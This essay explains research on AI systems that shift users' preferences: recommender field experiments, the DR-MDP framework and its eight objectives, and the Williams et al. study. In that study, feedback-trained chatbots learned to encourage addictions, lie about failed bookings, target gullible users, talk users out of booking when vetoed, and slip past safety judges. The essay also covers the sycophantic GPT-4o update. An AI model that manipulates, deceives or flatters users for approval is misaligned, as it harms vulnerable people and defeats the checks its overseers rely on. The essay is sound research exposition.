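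The two remedies therefore fail in different circumstances. A penalty can limit side effects, but it also resists changes that users would welcome. A path-specific objective does not resist those changes, but it relies on preferences being hard to change by accident. The paper suggests that political preferences may be fairly hard to change this way, because people are already exposed to many conflicting influences. Field experiments on real feeds give some evidence about this.

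### Experiments that switched a feed off

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, so later differences between the groups are effects of the feed. How to interpret those effects depends on what the researchers measured. Exposure is what appears on someone's screen, a belief is what they take to be true, and an attitude is how favourably they regard a person, group or policy. A preference should also explain their choices where the feed has no influence.

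The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a sample of consenting users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. This substantially changed what they saw, with more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. Political knowledge, a measure of belief, did not change significantly, and neither did polarisation or other key attitudes.

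A companion experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users, also for three months (summarised in Princeton SPIA, 2023). This cut political news in their feeds by more than half, according to NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. These users ended up knowing less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a third test that removed political adverts for six weeks for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

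These experiments don't establish that feeds leave people unchanged, because they altered the feeds of people who were already using a ranked one. If the feed had already influenced them and that influence was slow to wear off, removing the feed would show no effect. In the loudspeaker example, switching off the public music lowers the woman's taste from 6 to 5 in a week and to 4.5 in two, because the model includes no lasting effects. If she had joined a choir in the meantime, her taste might stay where it was.

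### Experiments on X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026), and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could switch the algorithm on for them and off for the rest.

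Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Neither party identification nor affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other, changed detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

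The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more conservative content and more posts from political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would then keep appearing in a chronological feed. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had not switched.

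Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and were easier to influence. The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on also come from only about 1,200 people. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, one of the researchers calls the effects small by the usual conventions, but points out that they appeared after only seven weeks. Nobody knows whether they would keep growing over years or level off.

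Over a seven-week experiment, opinions on current issues moved a little, but party identity did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper identities may take much longer than that to shift.

A more targeted change did affect feelings about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved posts that had at least four. After three days of ordinary use, one group spent a week with these posts pushed down the feed, and another spent a week with more of them added. Each group had its own control group.

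Exposure to these posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by 23% in the second. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards the opposing party rose by 2.11 degrees in the first group and fell by 2.48 in the second. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the effects ran in opposite directions, which is reassuring. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. These are changes in attitude, and the final survey came the day after the study ended, so it doesn't show whether they lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the final one.

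The preprint reports no significant change in engagement, although The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford describes a test of alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter that left average engagement across the three unchanged. The 30% loss in the simulation of Carroll and colleagues may therefore be a poor guide to what a platform would lose from gentler changes.

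These experiments show what happens to people when a feed changes, but they don't test Russell's click argument directly, because none compares a recommender that plans ahead with one that doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues note that their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, so X's algorithm may have favoured conservative posts for reasons unrelated to any gain from changing users' preferences.

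### The difficulty of measuring a preference

Of these outcomes, X users' ranking of policy priorities comes closest to a preference. In a survey outside the feed, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.11 standard deviations towards conservative priorities such as crime and immigration. But a woman who reads about more burglaries may rank crime higher because she now believes burglary is more common, without caring more about safety. By Bowles's definition, that is not a change of preference. Changes in which accounts people follow are ambiguous in the same way.

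Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the ranked feed with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The random feed is close to the random recommender that defines natural preference shifts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but Kalra found that this was mainly because people with more interest in such posts used the platform less. When they came across toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before.

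If the random feed had quickly weakened users' taste for toxic posts, we would expect the opposite. The finding fits better with users keeping that taste and seeing fewer of the posts they liked. It doesn't prove this, because preferences could change slowly while scarcity raises engagement in the short run. The finding also reveals a weakness in the random baseline. The simulated users had to keep picking items, but real users can leave, and those who stay on a random feed are not a representative sample of those who started.

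To measure a preference shift convincingly, researchers would need a comparison group that the feed had not already influenced, and they would have to let both groups choose from the same options somewhere the feed doesn't control. They would also have to check that both groups believed the same relevant facts, and repeat the test well after the feed had changed back. The experiments above meet some of these conditions, but none meets all.

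Field experiments could test the estimation method of Carroll and colleagues. A platform could train their model on ordinary records, use it to predict what people would click on after a switch to random posts, and compare the predictions with the results of a randomised trial. Accurate predictions would not prove that the model had identified people's true preferences, since different preferences can produce the same clicks. But if the predictions were wrong, the platform would have little reason to trust the model's estimate of how a new recommender would change people's preferences.

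## Reward learning when the human's reward function changes

A platform with a perfect model of how its feed changes people would still have to decide whether to optimise the feed for the preferences a user has at the start, at the end, or at each moment in between. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice for AI systems in general, including chatbots and personal assistants. They assume the designer knows how people change, so the difficulties they find don't come from poor estimates.

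### A decision process with many reward functions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a planning horizon of H steps.

A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has a whole family of reward functions:

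M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the sets of states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′ by action a. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ. Since T depends on the AI's action aₜ, the AI can change the person, as the loudspeakers changed the music listener.

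A cognitive state includes anything that affects how someone evaluates an outcome, so beliefs, moods and tiredness count along with preferences. Carroll and colleagues would rather model beliefs separately, but current reward-learning methods don't distinguish them from preferences. They therefore informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would infer from that person at that time. By this definition, someone who ranks crime as a higher priority after reading about more burglaries has a new reward function, though Bowles would say only their beliefs have changed.

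A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the most reward when R_θ scores every step, including steps the person spends in some other cognitive state. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. The designer then has to decide whose evaluation counts by choosing a utility function U(ξ), which scores a whole trajectory ξ of states, actions and cognitive states.

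### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which puts him in an influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural one. Bob scores the two actions like this:

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | 10 | −100 |
| **Influenced** | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even when he would believe them, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even when he wouldn't believe them. No policy is best for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

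An AI that maximises "real-time reward" scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning implicitly do this, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time. The first influencing action gets a reward of −100, because natural Bob evaluates it, and each later one gets 100. Over H steps, constant influence gives a total of 100(H − 2) and inaction gives 10H. Inaction gives more reward over one step (10 versus −100) and two steps (20 versus 0), but influence gives more over three (100 versus 30). A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal in this example at every horizon, which doesn't match these rewards or the main text.

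Over ten steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Natural Bob's throughout | 100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced Bob's throughout | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The total of 800 adds one score from natural Bob to nine from influenced Bob, so it is meaningful only if both use the same scale. As in the loudspeaker example, we can't tell from choices whether they do. If we subtract 95 from both of influenced Bob's scores, he makes exactly the same choices, but constant influence now earns −55 over ten steps, while inaction still earns 100. An AI maximizing the real-time objective would then leave Bob alone at any horizon.

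Carroll and colleagues take no position on whether such comparisons make sense, but point out that anyone who defends real-time reward needs them. They also consider the complaint that −100 understates natural Bob's objection, which should grow with the time he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores too, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

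Maximizing real-time reward can even lead the AI to act against a preference the person holds in every state. In another of the paper's examples, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other, so they prefer inaction by 5 points in both. Over ten steps, however, the AI earns 185 by influencing the person nine times and stopping at the last step, compared with 50 for never influencing them, because influence keeps the person in the state with the higher scores.

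A LessWrong post, *reward function learning the learning process*, defines a learning process as "unriggable" if the agent's own actions can't shift the reward function it expects to learn. An agent with such a process never pursues a policy that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. Real-time reward doesn't guarantee this, because the AI's actions help determine which reward function applies.

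### Influence relative to doing nothing

Like an induced preference shift, influence in a DR-MDP is relative to how the person would otherwise have changed. The baseline is an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The "natural reward evolution" is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states under that policy. A policy π influences the person's reward function if it produces a different distribution:

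P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if all of its optimal policies have this property. Real-time reward creates one in Bob's ten-step case.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. An objective that rewards an AI only for acting as randomly as possible has an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to change people, even though the AI gains nothing from the change. A path-specific objective removes only the gain from changing people. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because preferences may be easy to change by accident, as they were in the news simulation where Farquhar and colleagues tested their method.

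Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward is sure to create such an incentive. It covers DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, θ₀ and θ₁, and deterministic transitions. The person starts in θ₀ and moves to θ₁ only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a particular state that it can reach. There is no way back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run from s and θ. Let s₁ be the state just after the influencing action, and let Π₀ be the set of policies that never influence the person. If the DR-MDP is finite and there is a policy π such that

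r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε, with ε > 0 and the maximum taken over all π₀ in Π₀,

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for a sufficiently long horizon.

An AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person if it can eventually get more reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one. Making the change takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward the AI gives up in the process is limited, while the extra reward afterward grows with the planning horizon and eventually exceeds that loss.

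The theorem doesn't quite apply to Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the AI does nothing. If the influence were permanent, the averages would be 100 and 10 and the theorem would apply. Meeting the theorem's condition doesn't show that the change is bad, since a language tutor whose pupils come to enjoy harder books could also meet it. The theorem also relies on comparing scores across cognitive states, so subtracting 95 from influenced Bob's scores would remove the gap in averages.

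### Serving the preferences a person started with

Designers could instead learn a person's reward function at the start and use it to score everything that follows. On one interpretation, reward modelling already does this. The person's later preferences would not affect the AI's reward, so the AI might seem to have no reason to change them.

An AI that has learned a person's reward function may have a reason to prevent that person's preferences from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when researchers learn his reward function. The AI's best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happened to stop believing them, the AI would push him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning the reward function every month wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob would still ask for conspiracy theories after the AI had influenced him.

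They also work through a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. A finished dish scores 25 points and takes three onions and one plate. The player also gets pleasure worth θ from delivering each onion and 1 − θ from each plate. A dish is therefore worth 26 to a player who only enjoys plates and 28 to one who only enjoys onions. Players come to enjoy what they do, so each onion delivered moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

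Suppose the player starts at θ = 0. A robot maximising real-time reward could gain by blocking the plates until the player starts delivering onions. A robot maximising initial reward would try to stop the player from ever delivering an onion, even when doing so would raise the score, because the player might then start to like onions.

Optimizing for a person's initial reward function can also lead them to abandon the preferences it represents. The paper adapts an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. The best policy under his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though each further step has a reward of −10 under his new preferences.

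That −10 could be an arbitrarily large loss and the policy would stay the same. Optimising initial reward can therefore lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes by the preferences the person has at the time. The penalised recommender in Carroll's 2022 study had a mild version of this problem, because it reduced its users' present enjoyment somewhat to suit their earlier tastes.

### How far ahead the AI plans

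Krueger and colleagues treated short-sightedness as protection against systems that shift their own inputs. Other researchers had argued for longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two positions by separating three effects of horizon length.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes N steps to change somebody's mind, an AI trained on shorter episodes never has the chance to do it. A longer horizon also leaves more time for the reward gained from influence to exceed the reward lost in exerting it, as happens for Bob from the third step. But it can also discourage influence, because the total then includes later losses. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust, so it is the best choice only for a system with a short horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

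These effects can combine so that influence gives a higher total reward than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one example from the appendix, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third and 1 less at each step after that. Over five steps, inaction has the higher total (5 to 4). Influence has the higher total from six steps (10 to 6) to fifteen (19 to 15), and inaction does again from sixteen. A designer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore introduce slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive use.

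It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a platform trains a model to predict how long a user's whole visit will last if she sees a given video next, and always shows the video with the longest predicted visit. The platform plans only one step ahead in each decision, but it then retrains the model on the resulting visits, so the new predictions reflect the new policy. This loop is policy iteration, a standard way of solving long-horizon problems. With accurate enough predictions, it converges on the policy that a long-range planner would find.

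In practice, predictions are poor, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter and re-rank the results. The argument still applies to industrial systems that avoid long-range planning but reward recommendations for retention or return visits. Their effective horizon may be as long as the period covered by the metric they predict.

### Eight objectives and their failures

No choice of horizon removes every incentive for the AI to influence the human, so the paper compares eight objectives. In the table, R(t; θ) is the reward for step t as evaluated by a human in cognitive state θ. Under each objective, the AI maximises the expected value of the formula shown.

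| Objective | Formula | Motive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people into states with higher scores |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(t; θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all earlier views, so the AI influences Bob even when H = 1 |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(t; θ₀) | Later preferences earn nothing, so there is no reason to change them | Locks preferences in, or makes the reluctant poet write |
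| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given π_noop) R(t; θ) | People should develop as they would have without the AI | Gives no credit for improving on that path, and still makes the poet write |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ), using only policies without influence | With influence ruled out, serving the present person is safe | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future can't exploit its effects on it | Still chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
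| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(t; θ\*) | One cognitive state, θ\*, has the correct view | Somebody has to choose θ\*, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Choose a policy that is unambiguously desirable and Pareto efficient | Change people only where no version of them loses | Often permits only inaction |

The penalty in Carroll's 2022 study and the random default that Farquhar and colleagues used both resemble natural shifts reward. RLHF is harder to classify because its category depends on what counts as a step. If each word of a chatbot's answer is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge the answer after reading all of it and can be swayed by it. If each turn of a conversation is a step, RLHF looks myopic.

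These matches assume, among other things, that the AI can infer a person's cognitive state from its data. When it can't, the reward model blends the views of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues compare the result to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, starts from what every version of the person would accept. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if each cognitive state in Θ scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

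EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π when R_θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy scores higher for one cognitive state without scoring lower for another. The scores don't need a common scale, because each version of the person compares only their own.

In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade Taylor to take up either career. After taking up one, Taylor would prefer it to the other. But Taylor would rather have either job than stay undecided, both now and after taking up either career, so persuading Taylor to choose either one passes the test.

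In Bob's case, only inaction satisfies the rule. Natural Bob loses 110 points each time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing, so he would object to even one. Influenced Bob would score inaction at −1,000 over ten steps, but inaction still satisfies the rule, which requires only that he do no worse than that.

The veto extends to every cognitive state the AI could bring about. If the AI could also make Taylor hate both careers and prefer being stuck, those preferences could block both pushes even if Taylor never came to have them. Giving an AI new ways to change people can therefore rule out help that the test allowed before.

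The same scores can also describe a case where many people would want the AI to act. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many readers would side with energised Diana and natural Bob, but the two DR-MDPs are mathematically identical, so an objective based only on their structure must lead the AI to influence both people or neither.

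Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that reward learning could collect all the relevant information. Their formalism makes the choice explicit, though someone still has to decide which influence is legitimate.

### Putting θ into the state

A designer could treat θ as part of the state in an ordinary MDP and write a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) that never changes. The designer would still have to decide how to score a step on which the person's θ changes, because the old and new θ may give that step different rewards. If the old θ scores it, the objective is the same as real-time reward. Otherwise, the designer has to specify how the old and new θ each count.

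The paper proves that a suitable ordinary MDP exists for any U(ξ). Its state has to record the whole history, and the AI receives U(ξ) as a single reward at the end. A fixed reward function can therefore represent any choice of whose evaluation counts, but someone has to make that choice first.

Stigler and Becker similarly treated a changing taste as a growing stock of skill and left the utility function unchanged. This works well for describing behaviour, but using it to judge a life assumes that a person's scores at different times belong on one scale and that the total is what matters. Under those assumptions, their far-sighted heroin user came out better off, and the AI's influence on Bob comes out 700 points ahead. Carroll and colleagues accept Stigler and Becker's point about needless complexity, but argue that AI's influence on people matters too much to leave out of the model.

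The paper also draws on economics for some of its arguments. It discusses John Harsanyi's 1953 work on welfare under variable tastes and Elster's on adaptive preferences. Unambiguous desirability, one of the eight objectives, comes from "individual rationality", a condition in game theory that nobody should do worse by taking part in a deal than by staying out. However, the paper doesn't cite Bowles, and its basic model, the DR-MDP, extends the standard model in reinforcement learning.

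### Methods for preferences that drift

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that people's preferences drift constantly and that a reward model compresses many dimensions of value into one number. Researchers have since tried to handle drift in several technical papers, mostly by keeping the AI's estimate of those preferences up to date.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that learning from feedback reduces an agent's mistakes when a user's preferences change. If the preferences switch at most K times in T rounds, an agent that never uses feedback on its past actions makes a number of mistakes proportional to T, while one that corrects itself after the first error following each switch makes a number proportional to K. The proof considers a single switch at a random time. With 1,000 rounds, an agent without feedback does best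 by changing its behaviour halfway through, but it is still wrong about 250 times on average. An agent that learns from its errors would be wrong about once.

A system that receives regular feedback can still lag behind a person's changing preferences. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises reviews according to which aspects each reader cares about. In one test, a simulated reader's interest moved steadily from one aspect to another, and the system's estimates lagged because feedback arrives only after each summary. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't. The researchers suggest that randomness reduces early "lock-in", by which they mean the system getting stuck on certain evidence, rather than reward lock-in, where the system keeps the person from changing.

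*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with people who score an AI's behaviour while they watch it and whose standards shift as they go. It compares scores given within the same five-second window instead of fitting the scores directly. Each window has ten scores, which give up to 45 pairs, and differences below 5% of the scoring range count as no preference. If a rater becomes stricter and takes two points off everything, the comparisons within a window stay the same. The method thus avoids comparing scores given in different states of mind, at least when the drift changes only the overall level of the scores. If the rater comes to want the opposite of what she wanted before, comparisons from early and late windows will still conflict in the final reward model.

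Both the proof about switching and the test of *PREFER* use changes that the AI can't affect. *Pref-GUIDE* filters out drift in standards whatever its cause. If the AI can't affect the changes, θ in a DR-MDP doesn't depend on the AI's actions, so no objective could create an influence incentive. These changing preferences are still exogenous in the economist's sense, since the model doesn't explain them by anything in the interaction. If the AI can affect them, better tracking brings the system closer to maximising real-time reward, which creates an incentive to influence them.

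*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and deliberately changes people's feedback. Every reward-learning algorithm assumes a model of how people compare two pieces of behaviour. The researchers reworded the question they put to people so that the answers would fit the algorithm's model better. Asking how much a piece of behaviour improves the expected total reward led to better learned reward functions, but asking about regret (how far the behaviour falls short of the best available) did not do so consistently.

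This is probably a change in how people answer rather than in what they want. Bowles's test, which checks whether a change carries over to other situations, would help tell the two apart. A reward-learning method would infer a new θ in either case.

### Could θ belong to the AI?

The mathematics would also allow θ to represent an AI's own goal. Θ would then contain the goals the AI might have, and T would describe how its environment changes them. In Bob's case, the AI follows a fixed objective while Bob's reward function changes. If the AI's own goals changed, it would choose each action according to the goal it had at that step, so it couldn't be assumed to carry out one plan to the end.

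The paper's appendix describes a similar case, a variant of initial reward in which the AI replans at every step and scores the whole future by its current θ. Carroll and colleagues note that this is essentially the same as a procedure from earlier work on agents whose own reward function can be altered. Suppose such an agent has Bob's scores and plans ten steps ahead. With the natural goal, it compares 100 for staying as it is with −1,000 for constant influence, and stays as it is. With the influenced goal, it compares 1,000 with −1,000 and keeps that goal. Each goal leads to actions that preserve it, and the model doesn't determine which one the agent starts with.

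One could instead treat the developers as the actors, training steps as their actions, and the model's goals as θ. The inaction policy is then harder to define. Bob had preferences before he met the AI, but an untrained network may have nothing comparable, so it's unclear what training would influence. A developer could still compare two training methods, or compare further training with stopping.

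Developers also wouldn't usually give weight to each of the model's possible goals when judging the outcome. They would use their own standard, which amounts to a privileged reward, and most of the normative ambiguity would disappear. The main difficulty would be finding T, which here describes which training produces which goals. Carroll and colleagues could assume that they knew T because they were asking whose evaluation should count.

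## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot can influence the people who rate it in more ways than a recommender can. A recommender can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can flatter, advise or lie, and can word its answer differently for each user. Developers have mostly trained chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators, but some now also use ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are free, reflect what customers like, and help personalise the product. Training on them also makes a chatbot produce more of whatever earns a thumbs-up, including answers that users approve of for bad reasons.

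Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, and it replies that he did nothing wrong. He may give it a thumbs-up because he enjoys the praise, without taking the answer seriously. In that case, the chatbot has used flattery to get a good rating but hasn't changed what he believes or wants. If the answer convinces him that he was right, it has changed a belief. If he comes to care less about his sister, or to prefer the chatbot's company to hers, and this carries over to situations where the chatbot isn't involved, the chatbot has changed what he wants.

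### An experiment on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) extended the recommender argument to language models. Two of the researchers, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the penalty for preference shifts and on DR-MDPs. The team took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and trained it in four simulated settings.

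| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Therapy talk** | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| **Booking assistance** | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claim that the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| **Action advice** | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so the user is more likely to try it |
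| **Political questions** | Asks about a divisive topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Other language models played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers ran a new batch of conversations, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and adjusted the model to write more like the best and less like the worst. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits user feedback because, unlike most RLHF, it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

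Before training, the model behaved well in most conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. The chatbot didn't have to plan far ahead, because conversations lasted only one or two turns and flattering answers won approval immediately. Short-sightedness therefore didn't prevent the harm. In trials with up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about slower kinds of influence.

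Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their set-up is unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

The chatbot learned to exploit the rating. A lie about a booking also creates a false belief, but the experiment did not measure any change in what users wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore called the behavior "feedback gaming". They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects on users, such as changes in their preferences or values, though they note that the mathematics would allow either description.

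### Two users in a hundred

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom rated harmful encouragement highly. The chatbot had notes describing these susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

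An example with invented ratings shows why training favours encouraging only susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9, other users rate it 3, and everyone rates sound advice 7. A chatbot that always gives sound advice averages 7, and one that always encourages averages 3.12. One that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else sound advice averages 7.04. A developer watching the average would barely notice the difference, but encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 2 points, and the model can learn to respond to whatever in the text identifies that user.

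The cue need not be related to gullibility. In one variant, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users faster than it had with the original cue. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful. In another variant, the users' opening messages gave no clue, so the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users in these tests were susceptible. With the invented ratings, encouraging a user of unknown type raises the expected rating only if the chance that they are susceptible is above two thirds.

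Williams and colleagues also repeated the experiment on three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose substantially in these models too. For evidence from real people, they cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions. This supports the claim that models learn to exploit ratings, but not the claim that they target vulnerable users, since a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answers.

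### Remedies that partly failed

The first remedy was to mix standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the harm. Scores often stayed the same after training with 100% susceptible users, and they matched the original model's when 2% of users were susceptible.

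The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a generic instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, they removed most blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

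In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed many of these subtler conversations, even though it had access to the booking errors and had been instructed that hiding them was deceptive. A user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but someone who had decided not to travel might never find out that the tool had failed.

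### The chatbot's own dispositions

The simulated users followed fixed instructions for rating answers throughout the experiment, while the chatbot's behaviour varied in ways the training environment explains. The study grew out of research on changing users, and its main concern is harm to users, but judged by whose dispositions vary, it is at least as much a study of the agent.

Williams and colleagues describe the result as behaviours the model learned, not as a change in its goals. They compare the targeting of susceptible users to a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here ordinary training produced one.

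Some evidence suggests a disposition that extends beyond the trained setting. For example, the model trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings. Bowles requires this kind of carry-over before calling something a preference, though transfer between settings was uneven.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. In one pair of conversations, a man three days off methamphetamine was thinking of taking some to get through a week of work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote a plan to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back, and told him to take it. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, it wrote a plan to help him stay clean.

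More often, the model's reasoning presented harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning) and speculate that the model somehow internalises the justifications it gives users. They do not conclude that it intends to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces an answer. Milder prompts had also produced only vague reasons, so they used one that pushed the model to keep questioning its motives, and that prompt may have produced some of the motives it wrote down.

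### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. OpenAI rolled out an update to the chatbot's GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

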